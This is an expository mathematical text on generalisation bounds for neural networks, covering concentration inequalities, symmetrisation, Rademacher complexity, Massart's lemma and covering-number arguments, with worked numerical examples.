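# Covering-number and Rademacher bounds on the generalisation of neural networks

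## What a generalisation bound has to control

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a trained predictor can do on new data than on its training data. Engineers usually measure the error on examples held back from training. The bounds treated here need no held-out examples. They limit the error using a measure of the size or flexibility of the whole set of functions that training could have produced. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the basis for this approach around 1970. Neural networks have long been difficult to handle this way because they can express such rich sets of functions.

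### Examples, losses and networks

The data are pairs (x, y) of an input and a label. In the running example of *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025), x lists six attributes of a coffee, including acidity, price and origin, and y is a quality score between 0 and 1. The aim is to predict the score of a coffee that nobody has tasted yet. The pairs come from an unknown probability distribution. The label need not be a function of the input, since two tasters may score the same brand differently. A training sample S consists of n independent draws from this distribution, z₁ = (x₁, y₁), …, zₙ = (xₙ, yₙ).

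A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction. For classification the natural choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; for numerical labels it is often the squared difference. The population risk of a function f is its expected loss on a new example, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the training examples:

R(f) = E ℓ(f(x), y)  and  R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

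We can compute the empirical risk R̂(f) during training, but not the population risk R(f). The generalisation gap is the difference R(f) − R̂(f) for the trained network. This section assumes losses between 0 and 1 to keep the constants simple.

All of this assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The sample need not cover every kind of input, however. In Petersen and Zech's example, the taster avoids coffee costing less than one euro. The sample then contains no cheap coffee, and the predictor may be hopeless on it, but this hardly affects the risk as long as the taster keeps avoiding cheap coffee. If the taster changes shops, the guarantee no longer holds. Independence is a further assumption, and Petersen and Zech concede in a footnote that real samples typically violate it. A user could not detect either failure from the theorems below.

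A neural network builds f out of layers. With three layers and no frills it has the form

f(x) = A₃ ρ(A₂ ρ(A₁ x)),

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are matrices of adjustable numbers, the weights, and ρ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. The most common choice of ρ is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, t). Most networks also add an adjustable vector, the bias, at each layer. L stands for the number of layers, W for the largest layer width and D for the number of parameters. A network with 784 inputs, one output, L = 3 and W = 100 already has D = 88,701 parameters once biases are in. The hypothesis class F is the set of functions that the network can express as its weights vary, often subject to some limit on their size, and training searches F for a function with low empirical risk.

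### Why one function at a time is not enough

Take a single function f that somebody wrote down before collecting any data. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean R(f), and Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0007. Bounds like this one on how far a random quantity strays from its expectation are called concentration inequalities.

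The inequality can fail when applied directly to the trained network, as an example in von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) shows. Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with label −1 below one half and +1 from one half upwards. Let the "trained" classifier return the stored label on every training point and +1 everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0. A new point almost surely differs from all the stored ones, so the classifier labels it +1, which is wrong if the point is below one half. The population risk is therefore 1/2, no better than guessing, however large the training set.

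Hoeffding's inequality still holds here. Each fixed function has a few unlucky samples on which its empirical risk is far from its true risk, and these samples differ from function to function. On a second sample, the memorising classifier built from S would have an empirical risk near 1/2, as the inequality predicts. But S is one of its unlucky samples, and training selected the classifier because its empirical risk on S is low.

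The repair is to control every function in the class at once. The uniform deviation is

Δ(S) = sup { R(f) − R̂(f) : f in F },

where sup, the supremum, is in effect a maximum. Some statements put absolute values around the difference. Whatever function training returns, its generalisation gap is at most Δ(S), simply because the function belongs to F. So a bound on Δ(S), a uniform convergence bound, requires no knowledge of the training algorithm. It also covers algorithms that stop well short of the lowest empirical risk. For one that does reach the minimum, the two-sided version gives something more: its population risk exceeds the best in the class by at most twice the uniform deviation, one helping for the function that training chose and one for the best function.

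The bound must cover the worst function in F, including functions that training would never come close to. It is unclear how much this matters for neural networks. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf quote a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis that minimising empirical risk over F reliably approaches the best risk in F, as n grows, if and only if the uniform deviation tends to zero. Uniform control is therefore necessary for empirical risk minimisation to work as a general principle, but the theorem leaves open whether one particular training method might generalise on a class whose uniform deviation stays large.

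The remaining step is to measure F. For classes of yes-or-no functions, the classical measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces* (2026) recounts that Rademacher averages and a scale-sensitive version of the VC dimension are used for real-valued functions. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, look beyond the VC dimension for neural networks because it can be very large or even infinite, and bounds based on it are then of no direct use.

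### Covering numbers

One way to measure the size of a class F is to count how many functions it takes to approximate every member. Given a distance between functions and a number ε > 0, an ε-net is a finite set of functions such that every member of F lies within ε of one of them. The covering number is the size of the smallest ε-net, and its logarithm is the metric entropy.

A covering number depends on how the distance between two functions is measured. The sup norm over the domain takes their largest difference over all possible inputs, while the sup norm over the sample takes it over x₁, …, xₙ only. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, distinguish the two and add a third quantity, the largest sample covering number over all samples of size n.

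On the interval from 0 to 1, two lines x ↦ ax with slopes a between −1 and 1 differ most at x = 1, where the gap equals the difference of their slopes. The ten slopes −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9 therefore form a 0.1-net for these lines over the domain. If every sample point lies below one half, five slopes are enough over the sample. The saving is much larger for step functions, which jump from 0 to 1 at some threshold t. Any two of them differ by 1 somewhere between their thresholds, so for ε below 1/2 no finite net exists over the domain, but on n sample points they produce at most n + 1 different patterns.

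Suppose that the loss is κ-Lipschitz in the prediction, meaning that a change of t in the prediction changes the loss by at most κt. Replacing f by the nearest member of a net over the domain then changes R(f) and R̂(f) by at most κε each, so the infinite class reduces to a finite one with an added error of at most 2κε. A net over the sample controls only R̂(f), because R(f) also depends on inputs outside the sample, where the two functions may differ by much more than ε. To use the smaller count that a net over the sample gives, we must first remove the population risk from the formula.

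### Rademacher complexity

The other measure asks how well the class can fit noise. Attach to each sample point an independent random sign σᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on the sample S is

Rad(F, S) = E sup { (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) : f in F },

where the expectation is over the signs alone. Averaging over samples as well gives the Rademacher complexity Rad(F).

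A class with a single function has complexity 0, since the signs average out. The class containing the two constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity of about 0.08 at n = 100, because one of them correlates slightly with the signs whichever sign is in the majority. The class of all functions with values ±1 has complexity 1 on any sample of distinct points, because some function in it matches the signs perfectly.

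Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain why noise is related to generalisation by splitting the sample at random into two halves. The error rate of f on the first half minus its error rate on the second is (2/n) Σᵢ σᵢ eᵢ, where eᵢ is 1 if f errs on example i and 0 otherwise, and σᵢ is 1 if example i is in the first half and −1 if it is in the second. If the class has high complexity, then for a typical split it contains some function that does well on one half and badly on the other, just as an overfitted function does well on the training data and badly on new data.

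Conventions for defining Rademacher complexity differ, so constants from different papers may not be directly comparable. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, a standard reference, put 2/n in front of the sum and an absolute value around it, so their complexities are about twice the ones here. They also show that one sample and one draw of the signs are enough to estimate the complexity accurately. But computing the estimate requires maximising over the whole class, which is hard for the classes of interest, so theorists bound the complexity analytically instead.

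### Jensen's inequality and symmetrisation

The link between random signs and the uniform deviation rests on Jensen's inequality. If φ is a convex function, one whose graph never rises above its chords, then

φ(E Z) ≤ E φ(Z)

for any random quantity Z with a finite mean. Let Z be 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its mean is 1. For the convex function φ(t) = t² the left side is 1 and the right side is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. For concave functions the inequality turns round: the square root of the mean is 1, while the mean of the square roots is about 0.71.

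A maximum is also convex, which is the case needed here, so the maximum of expectations never exceeds the expectation of the maximum. For example, suppose one function scores 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, and a second function does the reverse. Each has mean 1/2, so the larger of the means is 1/2. The larger of the two scores is always 1, so its mean is 1. This mean is higher because it allows the function to be chosen after the toss.

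Now for the proof. Let G be the loss class, the set of functions g(z) = ℓ(f(x), y) as f runs over F. All suprema below run over g in G. The quantity to bound is

E Δ(S) = E sup { E g(z) − (1/n) Σᵢ g(zᵢ) }.

Imagine a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ, independent of the first and from the same distribution. Nobody has to collect it, and the usual name for it is a ghost sample. The population term E g(z) equals the expected average of g on the ghost sample, so Δ(S) is a supremum of expectations over the ghost sample. Jensen's inequality moves the supremum inside:

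E Δ(S) ≤ E sup { (1/n) Σᵢ [g(z′ᵢ) − g(zᵢ)] }.

The population risk has now gone, and only values at 2n points remain.

Next come the signs. Exchanging zᵢ and z′ᵢ flips the sign of the i-th bracket. Both points have the same distribution and all the points are independent, so the exchange leaves the expectation as it was. This holds for any choice of which pairs to exchange, hence also on average over random choices, and each bracket may carry a factor σᵢ at no cost. Finally, the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema:

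E Δ(S) ≤ E sup { (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(z′ᵢ) } + E sup { (1/n) Σᵢ (−σᵢ) g(zᵢ) } = 2 Rad(G).

The last equality holds because −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ. The factor 2 comes from this final split, which allows a different worst function for each sample.

### The standard theorem

Symmetrisation controls the average of Δ(S) over samples, but a user has just one sample. McDiarmid's inequality closes the distance. Suppose that replacing the i-th of n independent inputs changes the value of a function h by at most cᵢ, whatever the other inputs are. Then

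P( h − E h ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σᵢ cᵢ²).

Hoeffding's inequality is the special case in which h is an average. Proofs of both run through exponential moments, expectations of the form E exp(λZ), which the next section takes up. For h = Δ(S), replacing one example changes each empirical risk by at most 1/n, so every cᵢ is 1/n. Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every f in F then satisfies

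R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad(G) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The final term is small, about 0.015 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, and does not depend on the size of the network. If the bound uses the empirical complexity Rad(G, S) instead of Rad(G), the last term becomes 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), or about 0.05 for the same n and δ.

The complexity in the theorem is that of the class of losses, G, not the class of predictors, F. Bandeira and colleagues use one letter for both in their statement of the theorem, which can mislead. For classifiers with values ±1 and the 0–1 loss, a short calculation by Bartlett and Mendelson shows that 2 Rad(G) = Rad(F). A class that contains every labelling has Rad(F) = 1, so the theorem only bounds the memorising classifier's error rate by slightly more than 100%. This bound is correct but vacuous, meaning that it is no better than what was known without data.

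### From losses back to scores

For real-valued predictors the contraction principle does the conversion. If φ is κ-Lipschitz, then

Rad(φ∘F, S) ≤ κ Rad(F, S),

where φ∘F is the class of functions φ(f(x)). The proof deals with one sign at a time. Fix all the signs except the last, and write U(f) for the part of the sum that involves them. Averaging over the last sign leaves half the supremum, over pairs f and g from the class, of

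U(f) + U(g) + φ(f(xₙ)) − φ(g(xₙ)).

The Lipschitz property bounds the final difference by κ|f(xₙ) − g(xₙ)|. Swapping f and g does not change U(f) + U(g), so we can drop the absolute value without changing the supremum. This leaves the same expression with κf(xₙ) in place of φ(f(xₙ)). Repeating the step for each remaining sign completes the proof. The function φ may differ for each example, so it can depend on that example's label.

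The 0–1 loss is not Lipschitz in the score: it jumps from 1 to 0 as the score crosses the decision boundary. The way round this uses the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With two classes, labels ±1 and a single score f(x), the margin is y f(x), and a positive margin means a correct answer. For a chosen γ > 0 the margin loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises to γ, and stays at 0 from there on. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, and it is Lipschitz with constant 1/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every f in F satisfies

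P( y f(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ average margin loss on S + (2/γ) Rad(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

A large γ shrinks the middle term, but the empirical margin loss stays low only if the classifier is right by a wide margin on most training examples.

The user has to fix γ before seeing the data, or the old problem of choosing after the fact returns. Koltchinskii and Panchenko removed this restriction by applying the bound simultaneously to γ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This doubles the complexity term and adds √( ln log₂(2/γ) / n ), which is under 0.016 for γ = 0.001 and n = 10,000. Their method also improved an earlier bound by Bartlett for networks with L layers in which the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most A. If ρ has Lipschitz constant 1, Bartlett's bound contains the factor A^(L(L+1)/2) / γ^L, which Koltchinskii and Panchenko reduced to A^L / γ. For three layers and A = 10, the power of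 A drops from a million to a thousand, which is still large enough to make the bound vacuous at most sample sizes.

### Linear predictors

The simplest class on which to carry the calculation through is the set of linear predictors x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩, with weight vectors w of Euclidean length at most M and inputs of length at most B. Bartlett and Mendelson give the argument in a more general form, and Bandeira and colleagues spell out this case. By linearity,

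(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = (1/n) ⟨w, Σᵢ σᵢ xᵢ⟩.

The best w points in the direction of the vector Σᵢ σᵢ xᵢ and has full length M, so the supremum is (M/n) ‖Σᵢ σᵢ xᵢ‖. The expected length of that random vector is awkward, but its expected squared length is easy, and Jensen's inequality for the square root, which is concave, connects them:

E ‖Σᵢ σᵢ xᵢ‖ ≤ √( E ‖Σᵢ σᵢ xᵢ‖² ).

Expanding the square produces terms σᵢσⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. For i ≠ j the signs are independent with mean zero and the term vanishes on average. For i = j the product of signs is 1 and the term is ‖xᵢ‖², at most B². The sum is therefore at most nB², and

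Rad(F, S) ≤ (M/n) √(nB²) = BM/√n.

In the margin bound this becomes 2BM/(γ√n). With B = 1, M = 10 and γ = 1, the term is 0.2 for ten thousand examples and 0.02 for a million. Multiplying w by ten also multiplies every margin by ten, so M means little except relative to γ. The term does not depend on the number of coordinates of x, so a linear predictor with a billion weights gets the same guarantee as one with ten if B, M and γ are the same. The same argument holds in infinite-dimensional spaces.

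## A finite set of predictors: exponential moments and Jensen's inequality

Suppose the hypothesis class contains only N predictors f₁, …, f_N, all fixed before anyone collects the data. A research team might score N = 1,000,000 candidate models on the same n = 10,000 examples and keep the one with the lowest error. That model's expected error on new data is probably higher, because the team chose it partly for its luck on those examples. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is on average at most √(ln N / (2n)), or 0.026 here. The proof is a few lines long, and many neural network bounds are derived by reducing an infinite class to a finite one and then repeating the argument.

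The deviation of the j-th predictor is Zⱼ = R(fⱼ) − R̂(fⱼ), which has mean zero because fⱼ does not depend on the sample. We want to bound E maxⱼ Zⱼ. The n examples are independent, but the deviations may depend on each other in any way, since they are all computed from the same sample.

### Replacing a maximum by a sum

The largest of several non-negative numbers is at most their sum. How loose this bound is depends on the transformation we apply to the numbers before summing them.

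One way to bound the largest deviation is to add up the absolute values |Zⱼ|. A loss between 0 and 1 lies within 1/2 of the midpoint, so its variance is at most 1/4, and an average of n independent losses has variance at most 1/(4n). For n = 10,000, a typical deviation is therefore at most 0.005. With a million predictors, these bounds add up to 5,000, which is useless because the largest deviation cannot exceed 1.

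It helps to square first. By Jensen's inequality for the square,

(E max |Zⱼ|)² ≤ E max Zⱼ² ≤ Σⱼ E Zⱼ² ≤ N/(4n),

so E max Zⱼ ≤ √N/(2√n) = 5. This is a thousand times better and still vacuous. Squaring makes the largest deviation stand out from the rest, so the sum overestimates the maximum by less. A function that grows faster than the square should do better still, as long as its expectation stays under control. The treatment by van Handel (2016), in *Probability in High Dimension*, goes from the first power to p-th powers and on to the exponential function. For any λ > 0,

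exp(λ E max Zⱼ) ≤ E exp(λ max Zⱼ) ≤ Σⱼ E exp(λZⱼ).

The first step is Jensen's inequality for the exponential. The second uses the fact that exp(λ max Zⱼ) is the largest of the numbers exp(λZⱼ), hence at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E max Zⱼ ≤ (1/λ) ln Σⱼ E exp(λZⱼ).

The maximum has gone, and only the exponential moments of the individual deviations remain.

### Hoeffding's lemma

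Since the examples are independent, exp(λZⱼ) is a product of n independent factors, and its expectation is the product of their expectations. Each factor involves a single centred loss. Hoeffding's lemma takes care of it: if X has values between a and b, then for every real λ

E exp(λ(X − E X)) ≤ exp(λ²(b − a)²/8).

To prove this, we shift X so that its mean is zero and let ψ(λ) = ln E exp(λX). Then ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = E X = 0. Differentiating twice shows that ψ″(λ) is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution, in which the probability of each outcome x is multiplied by exp(λx) and the total is then rescaled to one. The reweighting does not change the range of X, so the variance is still at most (b − a)²/4. Integrating twice from zero gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8.

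The lemma's bound is close for small λ, as a fair coin with values ±1 shows. The coin's exponential moment at λ = 1 is 1.54, against a bound of 1.65, and at λ = 0.1 the two agree to four decimal places. The constant 1/8 cannot be made smaller. But the lemma uses only the range of X. A classifier that errs on 1% of examples has a loss with variance of about 0.01, yet the lemma gives it the same bound as a loss with variance 0.25.

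In Zⱼ each example contributes a term with range 1/n, hence a factor of at most exp(λ²/(8n²)). Multiplying n of them gives

E exp(λZⱼ) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

So Zⱼ is sub-Gaussian with variance factor 1/(4n), which is also the largest variance it could have.

### Choosing λ

Inserting this into the bound on the maximum leaves

E max Zⱼ ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/(8n).

The first term covers the cost of replacing the maximum by a sum. For any numbers z₁, …, z_N, the quantity (1/λ) ln Σⱼ exp(λzⱼ) lies between max zⱼ and max zⱼ + (ln N)/λ, and for large λ the largest term dominates the sum. The second term pulls the other way. A large λ gives so much weight to rare, large deviations that the exponential moments overstate what typically happens. The two terms are equal at λ = √(8n ln N), which is the best choice, and the result is

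E max Zⱼ ≤ √( ln N / (2n) ).

For N = 10⁶ and n = 10,000, the best λ is about 1,051 and each term contributes 0.013, which gives the 0.026 from the start of the section. Doubling or halving λ raises the total only to 0.033, so λ does not need to be chosen precisely.

The bound depends on N only through its logarithm because the chance that a single Zⱼ exceeds t falls roughly like exp(−2nt²), so a small increase in t offsets a large increase in the number of predictors. Doubling N from one million to two million raises the bound from 0.0263 to 0.0269. Squaring the original N multiplies the bound by √2, to 0.037.

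This bound can still be too large to be useful for neural networks. A computer stores each weight with finite precision, so the network with 88,701 parameters from the previous section defines a finite class. At 32 bits per parameter, the class contains at most 2^2,838,432 functions. The natural logarithm of this number is about two million, and for n = 10,000 the bound is 9.9. It drops below 1 at about a million examples and reaches 0.1 at about 98 million. The logarithm of the number of functions is proportional to the number of parameters D, so such a bound is useful only when n is large compared with D.

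### A guarantee for a single sample

The inequality so far concerns an average over samples. Exponential moments also bound the probability of a bad sample, through an argument known as the Chernoff bound. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applied to exp(λZⱼ), it gives

P(Zⱼ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt) E exp(λZⱼ) ≤ exp(−λt + λ²/(8n)).

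The best choice, λ = 4nt, turns the right-hand side into exp(−2nt²), which is the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that at least one of N events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and with it the chance that any deviation reaches t is at most N exp(−2nt²). Set this equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the set satisfies

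R(fⱼ) ≤ R̂(fⱼ) + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With δ = 0.01 and the same N and n, the last term is 0.030. The predictors need not have equal shares of δ, and unequal shares lead to the version of the bound with a prior, which is later used for large models.

Van Handel points out that the union bound and the bound on the expectation both use the fact that a maximum is at most a sum. For the union bound, the maximum is over the events' indicators, each of which is 1 if its event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 1 exactly when at least one event occurs. Integrating the tail probabilities over t also recovers the bound on the expectation, with a slightly worse constant.

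We can also get a guarantee for one sample by bounding the expectation first and then adding the fluctuation term from McDiarmid's inequality. In the example this gives 0.026 + 0.015 = 0.041, somewhat worse than 0.030. The online chapter *Rademacher complexity* notes that the number of predictors no longer appears in the confidence term. For a finite set, this separation alone does not improve the bound, because √(a + b) never exceeds √a + √b. It helps when another argument shows that the expected maximum is much smaller than √(ln N / (2n)), or when the class is infinite and the union bound does not apply directly.

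### Massart's lemma

The same proof works with random signs in place of random examples. Let A be a finite set of N vectors a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and let r be the largest Euclidean length among them. Massart's lemma states that

E max { Σᵢ σᵢaᵢ : a in A } ≤ r √(2 ln N).

The lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity and Massart's Lemma* prove it by the steps above. Jensen's inequality and the sum over A reduce the problem to bounding E exp(λ Σᵢ σᵢaᵢ) for a single vector, and this expectation splits into a product over i. Each σᵢaᵢ has mean zero and range 2|aᵢ|, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds its exponential moment by exp(λ²aᵢ²/2), and the product is at most exp(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives the bound (ln N)/λ + λr²/2, which equals r√(2 ln N) when λ = √(2 ln N)/r.

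To bound a Rademacher complexity, let A be the set of vectors (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) that the class produces on the sample, and divide by n. If the values lie between −1 and 1, then r ≤ √n and

Rad(F, S) ≤ √( 2 ln N / n ).

The two constant functions +1 and −1 have a complexity of about 0.08 at n = 100, and the lemma gives 0.12.

For a finite set of predictors, this route gives a worse bound on the generalisation gap than the direct one. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss reduces r to √n/2 without changing the complexity. Symmetrisation then bounds E max Zⱼ by twice the complexity, which gives √(2 ln N / n), twice the direct bound.

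N now counts patterns on the sample, which helps because even an infinite class may produce only a few. The step functions from the previous section produce at most n + 1 patterns, so the bound is 0.043 for n = 10,000 examples. We cannot use this count in the direct argument because the data determine which thresholds give different patterns.

A smaller r can tighten the bound further. If every predictor in the class errs on at most 4% of the sample, the vectors of 0–1 losses have length at most 0.2√n, so the bound falls to two fifths of its value at r = √n/2.

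### Heavy tails and p-th moments

Everything so far assumes bounded losses, but squared errors on incomes or insurance claims have no upper limit, and their exponential moments may be infinite. For example, if a loss exceeds x with probability x⁻⁴ for every x ≥ 1, the expectation of exp(λ·loss) is infinite for every λ > 0, because the exponential eventually outgrows any power of x. The bound on the maximum is then infinite too. In general, the method works only if the tail decays at least exponentially (van Handel).

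For losses that are never negative, only one direction suffers. The difference R(fⱼ) − R̂(fⱼ) cannot exceed R(fⱼ), and the elementary inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 leads to

E exp(λZⱼ) ≤ exp(λ²s/(2n)),

where s is the expected squared loss. A finite second moment is enough here. But a single enormous loss in the sample can push the empirical risk far above the population risk, and bounds on |R(fⱼ) − R̂(fⱼ)| have to allow for that.

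If exponentials are unavailable, powers may still work. Jensen's inequality for the p-th power, followed by the usual sum, gives

E max |Zⱼ| ≤ (E max |Zⱼ|^p)^(1/p) ≤ N^(1/p) · max (E |Zⱼ|^p)^(1/p).

The case p = 2 is the earlier variance bound. With heavy tails, the largest loss can actually grow like a power of N. If N independent losses each exceed x with probability x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1, the largest exceeds N^(1/4) with a probability of about 63% when N is large. For a million losses, N^(1/4) is about 32.

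With bounded losses every p is available, and the exponent becomes a parameter to tune, much as λ was. The moments grow with p, though. An inequality that Jentzen and Riekert (2020), in *Strong overall error analysis for the training of artificial neural networks via random initializations*, take from earlier work shows how fast: for p ≥ 2, averaging n independent copies of X gives a p-th moment root of at most √((p − 1)/n) times that of X − E X. They also show that the root for a single loss in [0, 1] is at most 4^(−1/p). Together,

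E max |Zⱼ| ≤ (N/4)^(1/p) √( (p − 1)/n ).

The first factor falls with p and the second rises. For N = 10⁶ and n = 10,000 the bound takes these values:

| p | Bound on E max \|Zⱼ\| |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.104 |
| 14 | 0.088 |
| 25 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.113 |

At p = ln N, which is about 14, the factor N^(1/p) equals e and the square root is about √(ln N / n), so the bound matches the rate from exponential moments up to a constant factor. The bound is smallest near p = 2 ln N.

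Even there the bound is three times the 0.027 that exponential moments give for absolute values. The gap comes from the moment inequality, whose constants are not the best possible for losses in [0, 1]. For a Gaussian variable with variance 1/(4n), the p-th root of the p-th absolute moment is about √(p/e)/(2√n) when p is large. Using this expression instead of the inequality and setting p = 2 ln N gives exactly √(ln N / (2n)). Van Handel notes that, for the tail probability of a single variable, the best moment bound is never worse than the Chernoff bound but is much harder to use.

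### Correlated deviations and nets

These proofs do not use any dependence between the deviations. If all N predictors are the same function, then E max Zⱼ = 0, but the bound still grows with N.

The bound is close to the actual value in the opposite case, when the deviations are independent. For n = 10,000, a million independent Gaussian deviations with variance 1/(4n) have an expected maximum of about 0.024, just below the bound of 0.026. The union bound counts a sample twice when two predictors both have large deviations on it, but this seldom happens when large deviations are rare and independent, so the sum of their probabilities is close to the probability that at least one occurs.

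Predictors in a neural network class are mostly near-copies of one another, which makes the finite-set bound loose. Step functions give a simple example. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, every label is 0, and a million thresholds are spaced evenly over the interval. By a classical limit theorem of Smirnov, the largest deviation averages about 0.63/√n for n examples, or 0.006 for 10,000. The finite-set bound is about four times as large, and it keeps growing as thresholds are added, while the true average levels off.

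The remedy is to apply the inequality only to predictors in a net, which differ appreciably, and to account separately for the distance between each function and its representative. (Chaining refines this with nets at several scales.) Papers by Arnulf Jentzen and co-authors do this for neural networks in order to bound the total error of a training procedure. In the decomposition that Jiao and colleagues describe, the expected excess risk is at most the sum of the approximation error of the class, twice the expected two-sided uniform deviation, and the error left by imperfect optimisation. The finite maximum arises in bounding the uniform deviation.

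The first of these papers, by Beck, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2020), in *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks*, works with tail probabilities. In the theorem, the sampling part of the chance that the trained network is more than ε away from the target function is at most

2 exp( D ln(c′/ε²) − ε⁴n/c ),

where c is a constant and c′ depends on the depth and width. The first term in the exponent comes from the size of the net, and the second from Hoeffding's inequality. The fourth power arises because an average distance of ε corresponds to an excess risk of order ε², and Hoeffding's exponent squares the deviation again.

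Jentzen and Welti (2020) replace this with p-th moments, which control the expectation and all higher moments of the uniform deviation. Let the D parameters range over a cube from −B to B in each coordinate. Suppose that changing every parameter by at most r changes the network's output by at most Λr, and that predictions and labels lie between 0 and 1. Cover the cube with N smaller cubes whose points all lie within r of the centre. The squared loss moves by at most 2Λr inside a small cube, and so do both risks, hence the deviation at any point exceeds the one at the centre by at most 4Λr. Summing p-th powers over the N centres gives

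(E sup |R − R̂|^p)^(1/p) ≤ N^(1/p) · ( 4Λr + 2√((p − 1)/n) ).

Jentzen and Welti choose r so that the two terms in the bracket are of the same order. The number N of small cubes is then at most κ^D, where κ is proportional to BΛ√n. By Jensen's inequality, the p-th root of the p-th moment never decreases as p increases, so a bound for large p also bounds the expectation. They therefore take p = 2D ln κ, twice the logarithm of κ^D. This makes the factor N^(1/p) at most √e, whereas with p = 1 it could be as large as κ^D. The choice matches p = 2 ln N from the finite case, and the resulting bound is of order √(D ln κ / n).

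The sensitivity Λ may grow exponentially with depth, but it appears only inside the logarithm, where it contributes a factor of about L. For inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1 and B ≥ 1, the final bound on the expected uniform deviation is

9 L (W + 1) √( ln(4 n^(1/L) (W + 1) B) / n ),

provided that W is at least the number of inputs as well as the largest layer width. Jentzen and Riekert replaced the moment inequality with the sharper one above, which lowers the 9 to 5 and turns the 4 inside the logarithm into an 8.

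For the network with 784 inputs, three layers and 88,701 parameters, with weights between −1 and 1, the bound with the constant 9 falls below 1 only after about seven billion examples, and the bound with the constant 5 after about two billion. These numbers are so large mostly because a late simplification replaces D by L(W + 1)². Putting the true D into Jentzen and Riekert's intermediate inequality reduces the requirement to about 62 million examples. That is still more than the one million needed when counting 32-bit weights. The worst-case value of Λ is about 1.5 billion, so the covering estimate uses about 46 bits per parameter.

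In the full theorem, Jentzen and Welti bound the average distance between the trained network and the target function. The sampling term in this bound decays only like ln(n)/n^(1/4), for the same reason that ε⁴ appeared earlier. They describe the overall speed of convergence as "presumably far from optimal". The optimisation term converges most slowly. Its proof uses only the K random starting points and ignores the gradient descent that follows, so, as Jentzen and Riekert remark, the guarantee is the same with no gradient steps at all. For the network above, halving this term would require multiplying K by 2 to the power of 3.7 million. The sampling term does not have this weakness, because it is a uniform convergence bound.

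## Networks with bounded weights: covering the class in the sup norm

Jentzen and Welti's covering argument relies on a sensitivity Λ such that changing every parameter by at most r changes the output by at most Λr. For ReLU networks with bounded weights, we can find such a Λ by following a small change through the layers. Rounding the weights to a grid then replaces the infinite class with a finite one that is easy to count. In *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, Ou and Bölcskei (2024) carry out this construction with explicit constants and prove that their count gives the correct growth rate for the metric entropy. The resulting generalisation bound is still vacuous for a network with 11,301 parameters trained on 60,000 examples.

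From here on, we assume that inputs lie in the cube [0,1]^d, that every weight and bias lies between −B and B for some B ≥ 1, and that W is at least the input dimension d.

### Following a change through the layers

Take two networks with the same architecture whose corresponding weights and biases differ by at most η. At every input in the cube, their outputs then differ by at most

L (W+1)^L B^(L−1) η.

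The proof tracks two quantities from layer to layer. The first is the largest absolute value any unit can take. A unit adds up at most W incoming values, each multiplied by a weight of size at most B, and a bias of size at most B. Since the inputs are at most 1, the values after l layers are at most ((W+1)B)^l. We can ignore the ReLU because it never increases the size of a number or the distance between two numbers.

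The other quantity is eₗ, the largest difference between corresponding units of the two networks after l layers. Differences from the layer below grow by a factor of at most WB as they pass through the weights. The layer's own weights also differ, which adds at most η(W+1) times the limit on the values below. Hence

eₗ ≤ WB·eₗ₋₁ + η(W+1)·((W+1)B)^(l−1).

Both networks receive the same input, so e₀ = 0, and induction gives eₗ ≤ l(W+1)^l B^(l−1) η. Setting l = L proves the claim.

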